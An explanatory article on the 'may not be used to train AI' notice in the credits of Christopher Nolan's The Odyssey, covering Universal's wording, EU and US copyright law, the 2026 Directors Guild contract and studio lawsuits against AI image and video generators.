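# The notice in The Odyssey's end credits against using the film to train AI

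## What the notice says and where it came from

*The Odyssey* is Christopher Nolan's film of Homer's epic, which Universal Pictures released in July 2026. Its end credits include a notice that nobody may use the film to train AI. Book publishers and record companies put out similar statements. People in the film business and the law disagree about how much such a notice achieves. Part of the disagreement concerns copyright law, which differs between the United States and the European Union. The rest concerns whether the companies that gather training data ever see such a notice, and whether a studio could prove that they had used its film.

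Nolan, who is president of the Directors Guild of America, the union of American film and television directors, drew attention to the notice himself while discussing AI on the *Hollywood Insiders* podcast. Lindsay (2026) covered the interview for TheWrap on 7 November in *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*. *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, on Film-News.co.uk, quotes him at greater length. Nolan said he was "very pleased" to see that the film's "boilerplate" included a message, "for the first time", that the film "cannot be ingested and used as training data". Many people had already had the chance to read the notice by then, as the film made back its $250 million budget in three days, according to Fortune's *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’* (2026).

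Nolan was describing the notice in conversation, so his words may not match the text on the screen. Nobody appears to have published a transcription or photograph of that text. The fan site Winter Is Coming went through the credits on 17 July in *The Odyssey features an unexpected surprise during its credits sequence* (2026). The article describes the closing song, which Nolan co-wrote, and the dedication to David Keighley, IMAX's first chief quality officer, but does not mention the notice.

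The best available guide is therefore the wording Universal used on an earlier film. Nolan's word "boilerplate" is some reason to expect a match, since boilerplate is standard text that a company reuses across documents. But Universal may have revised its text since then, and the earlier version contains neither "ingested" nor "training data".

### The wording on *The Bad Guys 2*

That earlier film is *The Bad Guys 2*, a cartoon from DreamWorks Animation, which has the same parent company as Universal Pictures. A Twitter user, Rendy Jones, posted about its closing credits on 29 July 2025, three days before the film opened. Kotaku's *The Bad Guys 2’s Credits Say The Film ‘May Not Be Used …’* and GamesRadar+'s *Dreamworks is fighting AI as fans find a warning at the end* (2025) printed matching versions of the notice. It is two sentences long, and the first contains most of the legal content.

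That sentence begins, "All rights in this work are reserved". Copyright gives the owner of a film exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it, adapt it, distribute it and show it in public. Anyone else needs the owner's permission, called a licence, or an exception in the law. A developer trains a model by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, which requires copies of the examples on the developer's own machines. With a film, that means obtaining a file, storing it and usually cutting it into clips or still frames. Collecting works for this purpose may infringe the owner's exclusive right of reproduction unless an exception covers it, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence and copyright*. The owner has that right with or without a notice, so the opening words add little by themselves.

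Universal makes the reservation "for purposes of laws in all jurisdictions pertaining to data mining or AI training". Data mining here means the automated analysis of large collections of works. Countries have different rules for it, and only some let an owner opt a work out. A studio that releases films worldwide has an obvious reason to use a single wording that could work as a reservation wherever local law recognises one, even if it has no such effect elsewhere.

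The sentence ends with the one law that Universal names, the EU's 2019 copyright directive: "including but not limited to Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790". Article 4 contains a general text and data mining exception, which lets anyone, including a for-profit company, copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. Under paragraph 3, the owner can take a work out of that exception by expressly reserving the rights in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable one for works online. This is commonly called an opt-out. Whether a line of text in a film's credits counts as "appropriate" is a separate question of European law.

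In 2025 coverage of Universal's policy, Gizmodo's *Universal Adds ‘No AI Training’ Warning to Movies* and CinemaBlend's *The Surprising Way How To Train Your Dragon Helped Jumpstart Universal’s Legal War Against AI* both wrongly said that this provision of European law allows studios to keep their films out of scientific research. The directive deals with scientific research in Article 3, which covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. The law article *All AIs on the EU* (2025) explains that owners may apply security measures to protect their works under Article 3, but can opt out only under Article 4. Universal's citation is therefore aimed at commercial developers, and a university group that qualifies under Article 3 could go on analysing *The Bad Guys 2* whatever its credits contain.

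The second sentence, "This work may not be used to train AI," is the one most viewers would remember. It does not mention a law, a country or a licence. In the United States, its force depends on fair use, the rule that some uses of a copyrighted work are lawful without permission. Courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work. If training on a film is fair use, the owner's refusal does not make it unlawful. If it is not fair use, the developer needs a licence whether or not the film carries a notice.

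The A.V. Club's *Experts say Universal's "How Not To Train Your AI" warning messages will …* pointed out that American judges had not settled that question when Universal adopted its wording. It also described the notice's citing only European law as a weakness. American copyright law has no opt-out procedure for data mining, so Universal had no American counterpart to Article 4(3) to cite.

### A second warning in the same credits

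Much of the coverage quoted Universal's general piracy warning instead of the AI notice. The warning, which also appears in the credits, reads in part: "Unauthorized duplication, distribution or exhibition may result in civil liability and criminal prosecution." No Film School's *Universal Sends Clear AI Message* presented this as the studio's message to AI companies, although it does not mention AI, and CinemaBlend did much the same. Gizmodo correctly treated the piracy warning as a more routine message that accompanies the ban on training.

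The confusion matters because only the piracy warning contains a threat. GamesRadar+'s *Jurassic World Rebirth studio Universal Pictures is cracking down on AI* described the new credits as a threat of legal action against people who train AI on the films. But the two sentences from *The Bad Guys 2* mention no penalty and do not say that Universal will sue. Universal may well sue. It had already joined Disney in suing the image-generation company Midjourney by the time of that article, but the threat comes from that lawsuit and the older piracy warning.

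Accounts also differ on which audiences see the European citation. Gizmodo and CinemaBlend, both drawing on a report in The Hollywood Reporter, placed it in prints shown outside the United States. Kotaku gave the text with the citation as the wording from early screenings and did not mention a foreign version. The Hollywood Reporter described the policy as "the worldwide insertion of the language", according to GamesRadar+. Universal may use more than one version, in which case American audiences could have seen a shorter notice than audiences abroad.

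### From *How to Train Your Dragon* to *The Odyssey*

Universal first used an anti-training line in the live-action *How to Train Your Dragon*, which came out in June 2025, according to Shibu (2025), in *Universal Pictures Just Added an Anti-AI Legal Warning*. *Jurassic World Rebirth* followed in July and *The Bad Guys 2* in August. By then the press was describing the line as a fixture of all the studio's new films. It was still in use the next spring, when Peter Glagowski spotted it in *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie* and wrote about it for Nintendo Wire (2026). He too gave the piracy warning as the "full warning". The record of what each film's credits contain is thin:

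| Film | Release | Published evidence of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Train Your Dragon* | June 2025 | The phrase "may not be used to train AI", from Shibu; "similar protections" to *The Bad Guys 2*, from Kotaku |
| *Jurassic World Rebirth* | July 2025 | The same phrase, from Gizmodo |
| *The Bad Guys 2* | August 2025 | Both sentences in full, from Kotaku and GamesRadar+ |
| *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie* | April 2026 | The same phrase, from Glagowski |
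| *The Odyssey* | July 2026 | Nolan's paraphrase, from Film-News.co.uk |

Universal had been putting the notice in its films for thirteen months before *The Odyssey*, so Nolan's "for the first time" cannot mean the first time in a Universal film. It probably means the first time in one of his own. His previous film, *Oppenheimer*, was also a Universal release, but it came out in July 2023, nearly two years before the studio adopted the wording. Nieuws.nl's Dutch report *Christopher Nolan vindt dat studio's zelf AI moeten aanpakken* (2026) instead says that Nolan was happy to see a message of this kind for the first time. That wording is a translation and carries less weight than the English, but it is compatible with the same explanation.

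Nothing in the remark suggests that Nolan asked for the notice. He sounds as if he found it there and approved. This fits how ownership usually works in the film business. He said on the podcast that, with very few exceptions, the Guild's members do not hold the copyright in the films they have worked on, and he did not claim that *The Odyssey* was an exception.

The usual reason is an American doctrine called "work made for hire". When an employee creates something as part of the job, the law treats the employer as its author and first owner. The same applies to work that a studio commissions for a film, if both sides sign a written agreement saying so. Studios routinely put such terms into directors' contracts. Without such terms, a film could have many owners, including the writer and the composer, and a distributor might need permission from all of them before selling it to a television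 channel.

The studio is normally the party that can reserve rights in a film, license it for training or sue over a copy. The director still has a financial interest through residuals, the payments film workers receive when a studio keeps earning money from a finished work. After his election as Guild president in September 2025, Nolan told Deadline that this income depends on how well the studios make money from their copyrights. This is the background to his view that the studios should protect films from AI developers.

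### Books, records and other studios

The book publisher Penguin Random House added similar wording to its copyright page in October 2024, about eight months before *How to Train Your Dragon* opened. Like Universal's notice, the new text forbids anyone to use or reproduce the work for training AI, and it expressly reserves the work from the European text and data mining exception, citing the same Article 4(3). Universal's reservation is slightly broader because it extends to the laws of "all jurisdictions", while Penguin Random House's refers only to the European directive.

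Music companies publish their statements on websites. IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, lists links to them in its *Reservations of Rights*, which also refers to Article 4. Universal Music Group, which is separate from Universal Pictures, has a *Reservation of Rights* that is much longer than the film studio's text. It prohibits using the company's recordings, artwork and lyrics for "the training, development or commercialization of an AI tool" without consent "in the form of a written license". This wording allows for the possibility of permission, which the credits of *The Bad Guys 2* don't mention.

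Individuals also use the formula. Mattias Rättzén, an intellectual property attorney, reserved his rights under Article 4(3) in the opening footnote of a law journal article. The reservation takes only a sentence to write, which helps explain why it has spread so easily. For the same reason, its presence in a film's credits is weak evidence of what a studio would do to enforce it.

The website No Film School expected many other studios to follow Universal. No prominent report has described an equivalent line in the credits of films from Disney, Warner Bros., Sony or Netflix. This is weak evidence that they have none, because few journalists study the last seconds of a credit roll. The notice in *The Odyssey* attracted little attention until Nolan mentioned it nearly four months after the release.

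Some film companies have put statements about AI in their credits to tell audiences how a film was made. PetaPixel's *Horror Film ‘Heretic’ Praised for ‘No Generative AI’ Message on Closing Credits* (2024) reported that A24's horror film *Heretic* ended with the sentence "No Generative AI was used in the making of this film". That sentence doesn't reserve any rights or forbid any use of the film. A film could carry either line without the other, since a studio might use AI heavily in production and still refuse to let anyone train on the result.

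Netflix also bans AI training, but it does so in its terms of use. The version dated 10 April 2026, quoted by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, bars various uses of the service in connection with the "training, testing, benchmarking or validation" of any machine learning model. ConductAtlas also quotes a nearly identical clause from Hulu, Disney's American streaming service. Customers accept these clauses as part of a contract when they sign up, whereas cinemagoers do not agree to anything by reading the notice in the credits of *The Odyssey*.

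## The case for the notice made by Universal, Nolan and the Directors Guild

Nolan brought up the notice while arguing about who should defend films against AI companies. He thinks the law already protects films, studios should enforce it, and directors may press them to do so because directors' income depends on it. Universal's stated reason for the wording is narrower. Five months before the podcast, the Directors Guild agreed to a new contract with the studios, which gives directors far more say over AI during production than over what happens to a finished film.

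### Nolan's argument

Nolan began by criticizing the word "AI". In remarks quoted in *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, he called it "too big a catchall term" and said that companies use it "to absolve themselves of responsibility". He said they want people to picture a Frankenstein's monster that might get out of control and change the world, without being accountable for it themselves. This matters for films because people at a company choose which works to copy for training. If that copying is unlawful, the company is answerable for it, as it would be for any other unlawful copying.

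He added that legislation already protects creators. On this view, studios do not have to wait for Congress to write an AI law, and the notice only asserts an existing right in public.

Developers can argue that training on the film is fair use, but Nolan expects that defense to fail. He said that companies "hide behind fair-use provisions" and that "longer term that won't hold up in court". He also mentioned "some significant judgments against it", but is not quoted naming any. Much of his argument depends on this prediction, because a notice in the credits cannot prevent fair use.

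Even if he is right, directors will rarely bring the cases themselves. American law allows only the owner of a right under copyright to sue over its infringement. Since very few of the Guild's members own their films, Nolan said of protecting the copyrights, "We can't do that," and that it is "down to the studios".

Directors still have money at stake through their residuals. Nolan told Deadline that the Guild is constantly asking companies whether they are "maximising the value" of directors' work. He did not say how AI training would reduce that value, but it could plausibly do so in two ways. A developer that uses a film without paying deprives the studio of a possible licence fee, and a model that can produce convincing imitations may draw audiences away from the original. The lost fee would affect directors only if they would have received part of it.

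This gives directors a good reason to want their films protected, but a weaker one to want the studio to refuse every AI company. A director who lives partly on residuals might earn more if the studio sold permission at a good price and shared the proceeds. Nolan's question about maximising value is as compatible with selling permission as with refusing it.

Russell Hollander, the Guild's national executive director, emphasised copyright before Nolan did. In a discussion the Guild reported in March 2024, he described robust copyright laws as a crucial defence against the theft and distortion of creative work, and listed consent and fair compensation among the Guild's other concerns (DGA, 2024). Nolan, who served on the Guild's AI committee before becoming president, has gone further by demanding that the studios use the copyrights they hold. He said the Guild is "very focused" on holding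 them to account for that. On this view, the notice in *The Odyssey* is welcome mainly as a sign that one studio intends to assert its rights.

### Universal's reasons

Universal's explanation dates from the summer of 2025, when The Hollywood Reporter covered the new wording. According to PetaPixel's *Universal Pictures Adds ‘May Not Be Used to Train AI’*, which relays that report, the studio believes an explicit statement on the films themselves will make it harder for technology companies to extract data from them.

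That is a belief about the notice's effect, with little explanation of how the notice would achieve it. The most direct way would be to legally opt the film out of data mining in countries that allow such opt-outs. A refusal might also make it harder for a developer to argue later that it didn't know the owner objected. Both depend on details of the law, and the second also depends on somebody having seen the credits.

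Putting the statement in the film also has a practical advantage. Films circulate in many forms, including discs, downloads and pirated files. A refusal on Universal's website doesn't accompany those copies, and a streaming service's terms bind only its customers. A line in the credits is in every complete copy of the film, including those that reach people who have never dealt with Universal.

Universal gave this explanation about eleven months before *The Odyssey* opened, and it applied to the studio's films in general. Film-News.co.uk's account of Nolan's podcast interview includes no response from the studio, so Universal's general policy is the best guide to its thinking about *The Odyssey*.

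### What the Guild's 2026 contract provides

The Guild negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios, including Universal. They reached a tentative agreement on 9 June 2026, and later that month the DGA (2026) announced that members had voted "overwhelmingly" to ratify it. According to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*, the contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, so it took effect the month *The Odyssey* reached cinemas.

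The DGA's highlights of the deal, published on 12 June, list two items on AI (DGA, 2026). One renews safeguards from the 2023 contract, under which a person must continue to do the work of the Guild's members. The other gives directors control over AI-generated footage and sets up an employer-funded training programme in new skills. Neither covers the use of finished films to train AI.

TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that a studio must disclose, while negotiating a director's employment, whether and how it will use AI on the project. It also said the renewed 2023 terms explicitly bar studios from delegating members' work to generative AI. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) explains the new rule on footage to television directors with the phrase "footage is footage", meaning that a director has the same creative rights over a shot whether it comes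 from a camera, a computer or some other technology.

These protections are substantial while a director is making a film, and they would have mattered if Universal had wanted to use AI to generate a sea monster for *The Odyssey* over Nolan's objections. They do not apply to an AI company that obtains a copy of the film after its release.

The contract contains a term on AI training, although the Guild left it out of its highlights. According to the Miami Herald, a studio must tell the Guild if it licenses a director's work as training data for generative AI. The law firm Jackson Lewis, in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), similarly described an obligation to be transparent about licensing work "to train commercial GAI [generative AI] systems". An unsigned article, *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, also reports that the studios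 agreed to meet the Guild about such licences and to "bargain" over any compensation that members may be due.

"Bargain" is probably too strong, because the same article describes the term as consistent with what the writers and actors obtained, and their terms require only a meeting to discuss the licence. None of these accounts mentions a director's right to refuse a licence, or a fixed payment if the studio grants one. As reported, the contract restricts the use of AI in making films but leaves studios free to license members' finished films for training. Lindsay reported that Nolan praised the two sides for negotiating "excellent language and guardrails", which is a fair description of the production rules but a generous one of the term on training.

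The writers' contract shows how narrow a duty of this kind can be. Under the Writers Guild of America's text (WGA, 2026), a studio that licenses scripts to train a generative AI system must give written notice and, if the union asks, meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The duty applies only if the licensee is unaffiliated with the studio, the studio receives compensation, and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio could train its own private model on its scripts without triggering the duty. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, accepted almost identical terms for recorded performances, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). RedShark News (2026) criticised the writers' deal for not requiring any payment when a studio licenses scripts for training. Members approved both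 deals anyway, with 90.4% of the vote among writers and 91.42% among actors, according to TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (2026).

TheWrap reported that the AMPTP refused to share revenue from AI models open to the public. According to insiders, it argued that studios had not yet worked out how to earn tangible income from licences for such models, and that it did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. Disney had come closest to a real deal through a partnership with OpenAI, but the partnership collapsed earlier in 2026 after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora.

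Nolan was pleased with the notice, but it refuses permission only to outsiders. It does not bind Universal, which could still license *The Odyssey* to an AI company. If the directors' term works like the writers', the Guild would then receive a letter and could ask for a meeting.

### Lawsuits and letters to AI companies

Universal has gone to court as well as publishing warnings. It and Disney sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in a federal court in California on 11 June 2025. *How to Train Your Dragon*, the first film with the notice, opened in American cinemas two days later.

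The complaint is mostly about the pictures Midjourney's system produces at customers' request. Shibu reported that the studios accuse the company of duplicating famous characters and of earning part of its $300 million in revenue the previous year that way. Universal's examples include Po from *Kung Fu Panda* and Hiccup from *How to Train Your Dragon*. The studios also allege that Midjourney copied their works to train its models, which Midjourney argues is fair use. Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar suit on 4 September 2025 over characters such as Superman and Bugs Bunny, and also accused Midjourney of training on its works without permission.

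By August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and Universal's parent, NBCUniversal, had urged the court to reject Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The dispute concerned a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the secondary liability of internet providers. Secondary liability is responsibility for infringement by someone else, such as a customer who requests a picture of Po. The studios argued that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Even if Midjourney wins this point, the allegation about training should survive, because Midjourney itself would have made the copies used for training.

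Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California on 16 September 2025. MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, an image and video generator that it had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The studios allege that MiniMax trained Hailuo AI on their films and programmes without permission, and that the service produces their characters on request. MiniMax has its headquarters in Shanghai, which could make a judgment harder to enforce.

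ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and users were soon sharing clips of well-known characters and actors. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on 13 February. Paramount and the Motion Picture Association, the trade body that represents Universal and the other big studios, sent them too. Such letters often come before a court case but do not start one. Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a pirated library of Disney characters. This comes close to an allegation about training, because it concerns what ByteDance put into the system before any customer used it. ByteDance responded by promising stronger safeguards against unauthorised use by its users. Such safeguards can stop a model from producing Darth Vader, but they do nothing about copies that a developer has already made for training.

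These actions make Universal's notice more credible, because a developer has reason to think the studio may sue. They are weaker evidence that the notice itself is useful. Universal sued Midjourney before any film with the notice came out, so it evidently thought it could sue without one. The studios have also focused on recognisable characters in AI output, which anyone can find by typing a request, whereas training data usually stays secret unless a court orders the developer to disclose it. It would be much harder to build a case against a company that trained on *The Odyssey* but blocked any output resembling it.

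### Whether the Guild can make a studio sue

Nolan plans to hold the studios to account, but only the studio can decide to enforce its copyright, and no published account of the 2026 contract mentions a duty to do so. A studio might have sensible commercial reasons not to sue. Lawsuits are expensive, and losing one could establish that training on films is fair use. The AI company might also be a future business partner. Disney was suing one AI company while it planned a service with another.

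To the extent that the Guild has answered this publicly, it relies on persuasion and shared interests. Nolan has conceded that directors cannot enforce the copyrights themselves, but he described the Guild as "constantly in dialogue" with the companies about the value of their films. A studio that lets developers take its films for nothing loses money, and so do its directors. In its statement on the ratified contract, the Guild also listed legislative advocacy and contract enforcement among the ways it has fought for members over its 90 years.

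This answer is reasonable where unlicensed training harms both the studio and its directors. It is less convincing where their interests differ, as they would if Universal settled with an AI company for a licence fee and kept the money. The duty to notify the Guild would help in that case, because the Guild would know about the deal and could ask for a share. Real licensing income would also weaken the AMPTP's reason for refusing to share it, which was that the deals were hypothetical. But the contract runs until June 2030, and until then the studios can discuss payment without agreeing to any.

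## The case that the notice changes nothing

Nolan and the Guild assume that an AI company needs a studio's permission to train on its films. AI developers say it doesn't, and that a studio's refusal therefore has no legal effect. Some copyright lawyers accept that unlicensed training may be infringement but still think the notice adds little. They think Universal would have the same rights without it, and just as much trouble proving that a developer had used its film.

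### Why developers say they need no permission

Midjourney (2025) set out the argument on 6 August 2025 in its answer to Disney and Universal's complaint. It says that it trained its models on billions of publicly available images, each paired with a text description. During training, the model records statistical relationships between the words and the visual features of the images. When a customer types a request, the model uses those relationships to make a new picture rather than retrieving a stored one. Midjourney compares this to the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques through practice rather than memorising individual works.

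The comparison has a legal purpose. Copyright protects the particular way a film presents a shipwreck, but not general knowledge of how shipwrecks look. If a model takes only that knowledge, its developer can say it has used nothing that belongs to the studio. The developer must still justify the copies made to train the model, and Midjourney relies on fair use for this. It calls training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that training puts the works to a new purpose instead of competing with them, and cites two Californian rulings from June 2025 that described training in similar terms.

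If that is right, the notice in *The Odyssey* does not change the answer under American law. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a rap group had parodied "Oh, Pretty Woman" even though the song's owner had refused permission. The Supreme Court said that a fair use needs no permission and that a refusal does not count against the user. On the developers' view, a studio cannot stop training by printing a ban in the credits, just as a publisher cannot stop critics from quoting a novel by printing a ban on reviews in it.

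Larger companies have made the same case to governments. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that its models learn from works, extract patterns from them and are trained not to replicate them for the public, TechSpot reported. OpenAI asked for a "freedom to learn" and warned that restrictions on American companies would help Chinese competitors that faced none. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* describes training on the open web as "a transformational fair use" under American law. In a later policy paper, Google compared training to "an art student taking inspiration from walking through a gallery", according to Search Engine Journal.

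The developers also argue that asking permission would be impractical. EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* quotes Google's complaint about "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". Meta told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a licensing system would cause chaos, because developers would have to identify millions of owners. It added that any fair royalty would be tiny, because a single work matters so little in such a large collection. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Lords that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright now covers almost every kind of human expression.

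Google (2025) made an economic version of this argument to the British government. It said that AI development had become established in countries with fair use or with a data mining exception that covers commercial uses, such as Japan and Singapore. Ministers were then considering an exception for Britain but have since abandoned the plan, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

The argument about patterns describes the finished model more convincingly than it describes how the developer made it. A developer that trains on *The Odyssey* needs a file of the film, whereas an art student can walk through a gallery without taking home a copy of every painting. A film student who wanted a file would have to buy or rent one. Midjourney's fair use defence covers this copying, since it applies "to the extent that Midjourney made any unauthorized copies". But this copying is also what the studios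 say is unlawful, and what the model learned afterwards does not settle whether they are right.

The argument about scale is also weaker for films than for most training data. Nobody could find the owners of billions of pictures from the web, but a handful of studios own most of the big Hollywood films, and each film's credits name the owner. A developer could negotiate with a few companies for thousands of films. It might dislike the price, or a studio might refuse to sell, but neither is the problem that Meta described.

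In its answer, Midjourney also argues, as a fallback, that the studios may have licensed their works to it, perhaps by implication, or acquiesced in what it did. Universal would find that defence easier to rebut for a film whose credits expressly refuse permission. The point is minor in the case, but it means a refusal could matter even on the developers' own pleading, which is in tension with the claim that an owner's wishes are irrelevant.

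### Midjourney's demand for the studios' AI records

Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy, saying they "cannot have it both ways". According to its answer, dozens of its subscribers have accounts linked to the studios' corporate email addresses, and many of the visual effects companies that work for the studios use its service too. It also alleges that the studios are themselves training AI models on other people's works. It made that allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they do not yet have direct proof.

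To get that proof, Midjourney asked for the studios' business plans for AI, research reports, training datasets, board presentations and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle* (2026), a Variety story reprinted by Hiru News, describes these demands. Midjourney separately asked for every prompt that the studios' side had typed into its system while preparing the complaint, including those that produced nothing useful.

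Midjourney wants the records for two reasons. If the studios train models in the same way, it can argue that the film industry regards such training as fair. It can also argue "unclean hands", a defence that may deny a remedy to someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. Universal could also be embarrassed if it had trained its own tools on other companies' films without asking, because the credits of *The Odyssey* would then state a rule that the studio did not follow itself.

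Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin decided the request on 15 June 2026. The copyright scholar Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn’t*, gives the details:

| What Midjourney wanted | What the studios must hand over |
|---|---|
| Records of AI tools that make images or video for consumers | Documents showing any development, training or approval of such tools featuring the works in the case, including datasets, data sources or model weights |
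| Records of AI tools for internal use | Nothing |
| Prompts behind the images in the complaint | The prompts and the pictures produced alongside, which the studios had already agreed to supply |
| Prompts the studios tried but left out of the complaint | Nothing, because they are part of the lawyers' preparation for the case |

Press accounts describe the result differently. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, wrote that the judge denied the request, while Atkins (2026), in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, stressed that he ordered the studios to produce some data. *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) comes closest to the actual result with the word "mostly".

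Richlin's main reason was that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the owner's work, so the owner's own experiments with AI are largely irrelevant. He accepted that industry custom might be somewhat relevant, but noted that courts "consistently reject" the excuse that everyone else is doing it. He was stricter about unclean hands, which would require serious misconduct by the studios that was directly related to their claims and had injured Midjourney. A studio that trained a private tool on someone else's cartoons might have wronged their owner, but it is hard to see how that would have injured Midjourney.

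Tushnet was only partly persuaded. Richlin relied on a Supreme Court statement that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. But Tushnet pointed out that if the studios train image generators, their purpose is the same as Midjourney's and only the user is different. She also thought the ruling on unused prompts would make it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing picture from the system.

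Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to overturn the limits. In a filing of 29 June quoted by Grant, it said that if the studios were scraping the internet for training data, this would be "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use". Its lawyer, Bobby Ghajar, argued that a private tool for storyboards would be as good evidence of this as a public one. David Singer, for the studios, had already called the request a "fishing expedition". He said the studios only wanted Midjourney to stop copying their films and distributing their characters, and did not want to stop AI technology or even close the company.

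Kronstadt heard the motion on 17 August. According to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026), he questioned the limits on discovery and suggested that the studios' use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets and to fair use. He doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so Midjourney may get more discovery than Richlin allowed.

Even damaging records would have a limited effect on the notice. They could strengthen Midjourney's argument that training is fair use, and if a court accepted that argument, Universal's refusal would not matter. If the court rejected it, Midjourney would still need permission to use *The Odyssey*, although Universal's treatment of other people's films would give those people a claim against Universal.

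### What developers do when owners object

No AI developer appears to have responded publicly to Universal's notices on *The Odyssey* or the films before it. Midjourney came closest in its answer to the studios' lawsuit, filed about eight weeks after *How to Train Your Dragon* opened. In a passage that does not mention the credits, it denied that owning the copyrights lets the studios forbid others to train AI on their films.

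More direct objections from studios have had little apparent effect on Midjourney. It admits that Disney wrote to it on 11 December 2024, that NBCUniversal wrote shortly before the lawsuit, and that it replied to neither letter before they sued. It also admits that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works, although it blocks nudity and some violent images. It says that the law does not require such measures, and that the studios should have used its takedown procedure, which means listing each offending image and its web address. Using that procedure to remove a picture of Shrek from Midjourney's website would still leave the film *Shrek* in the training data.

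OpenAI has been more responsive, mostly about what its products generate. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool meant to let creators say whether OpenAI could train on their works. It planned to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date.

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 then provoked a larger dispute. Just before Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies that copyrighted characters could appear in users' videos unless the owners opted out. Clips of famous cartoon characters spread within days. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that owners would get finer control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system that already applied to real people's faces. The Motion Picture Association replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the owners'.

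OpenAI made this concession within a week, under pressure from companies that could sue, but it covered only which characters users could put in their videos. OpenAI had already trained the model, and Altman did not offer to retrain it without the films of owners who objected. The new system lasted only until OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026. A block on characters helps a director who dislikes seeing imitations of a film, but like ByteDance's safeguards, it does not keep the film out of training.

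Google offers a control called Google-Extended, which lets website owners keep their pages out of the training data for its Gemini models by adding an instruction to a small file on the site. Search Engine Journal reports that Google recommends controls of this kind to publishers who do not want it to use their content. Universal could protect its own website this way, but a clip from *The Odyssey* on someone else's site would be excluded only if that site's owner had also added the instruction.

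The social network X supplies its users' posts for training xAI's chatbot, Grok, and since 2024 users have been able to withhold theirs through a setting. A studio could use the setting for its own account, but that wouldn't withhold scenes from the film that other people posted.

All these systems require the owner to find and follow each company's procedure. Universal instead used its notice to announce one refusal to everybody, but developers have shown little sign of accepting refusals in that form. They have practical reasons, since software can act on an instruction in a known file, while somebody has to watch the credits to find a notice there.

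Some AI companies have promised more in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and its copyright chapter includes a commitment to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the whole code that summer. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach.

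Google and OpenAI say in Washington that training needs no permission, but they have agreed in Brussels to respect some refusals. The positions are consistent because European law gives owners an opt-out and American law does not. The claim that a refusal has no effect therefore has to be made country by country. Developers who signed the copyright chapter cannot make it about Europe without qualification, though they can still dispute whether a line in a film's credits is the kind of refusal they agreed to respect.

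### The sceptical lawyers

In August 2025, soon after *The Bad Guys 2* opened, Vulture asked several legal experts what Universal's wording would achieve. The A.V. Club summarised their verdict as next to nothing. Unlike Midjourney, they did not base this on a belief that training is lawful. They gave three main reasons:

- A studio must first prove that the company trained on its film. It is easy to compare a generated Shrek with the real one, but much harder to show where a merely similar green swamp-dweller came from, because training datasets mix together so much material.
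- Studios publish large numbers of trailers and promotional images. A company could train on those, and perhaps never handle a copy of the film with the warning in it.
- A disclaimer cannot settle the open question of whether training is fair use.

The first reason is the most serious for Universal, since a right is of little use to an owner who cannot show a violation. The notice does not help Universal show one. It is written for people to read, and a model trained on the whole of *The Odyssey* will not necessarily produce any trace of the notice.

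An image generator could learn what Nolan's Odysseus looks like from posters and publicity stills alone. Midjourney says in its defence that it trained on publicly available images, and that only a small fraction of them may contain frames from the studios' films and programmes. But the studio usually owns the posters and stills too, and if training on a film requires a licence, so does training on its trailer, with or without a warning at the end. The notice's absence from the trailer matters only if the notice itself has legal force, as it might in Europe, or if Universal needs to show that the AI company knew about its objection.

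The lawyers' argument could therefore be right even if the studios won completely. A court could hold that Midjourney infringed Universal's copyrights by training on its films, but the reason would be that Universal owned the films and had not licensed them, whatever their credits contained.

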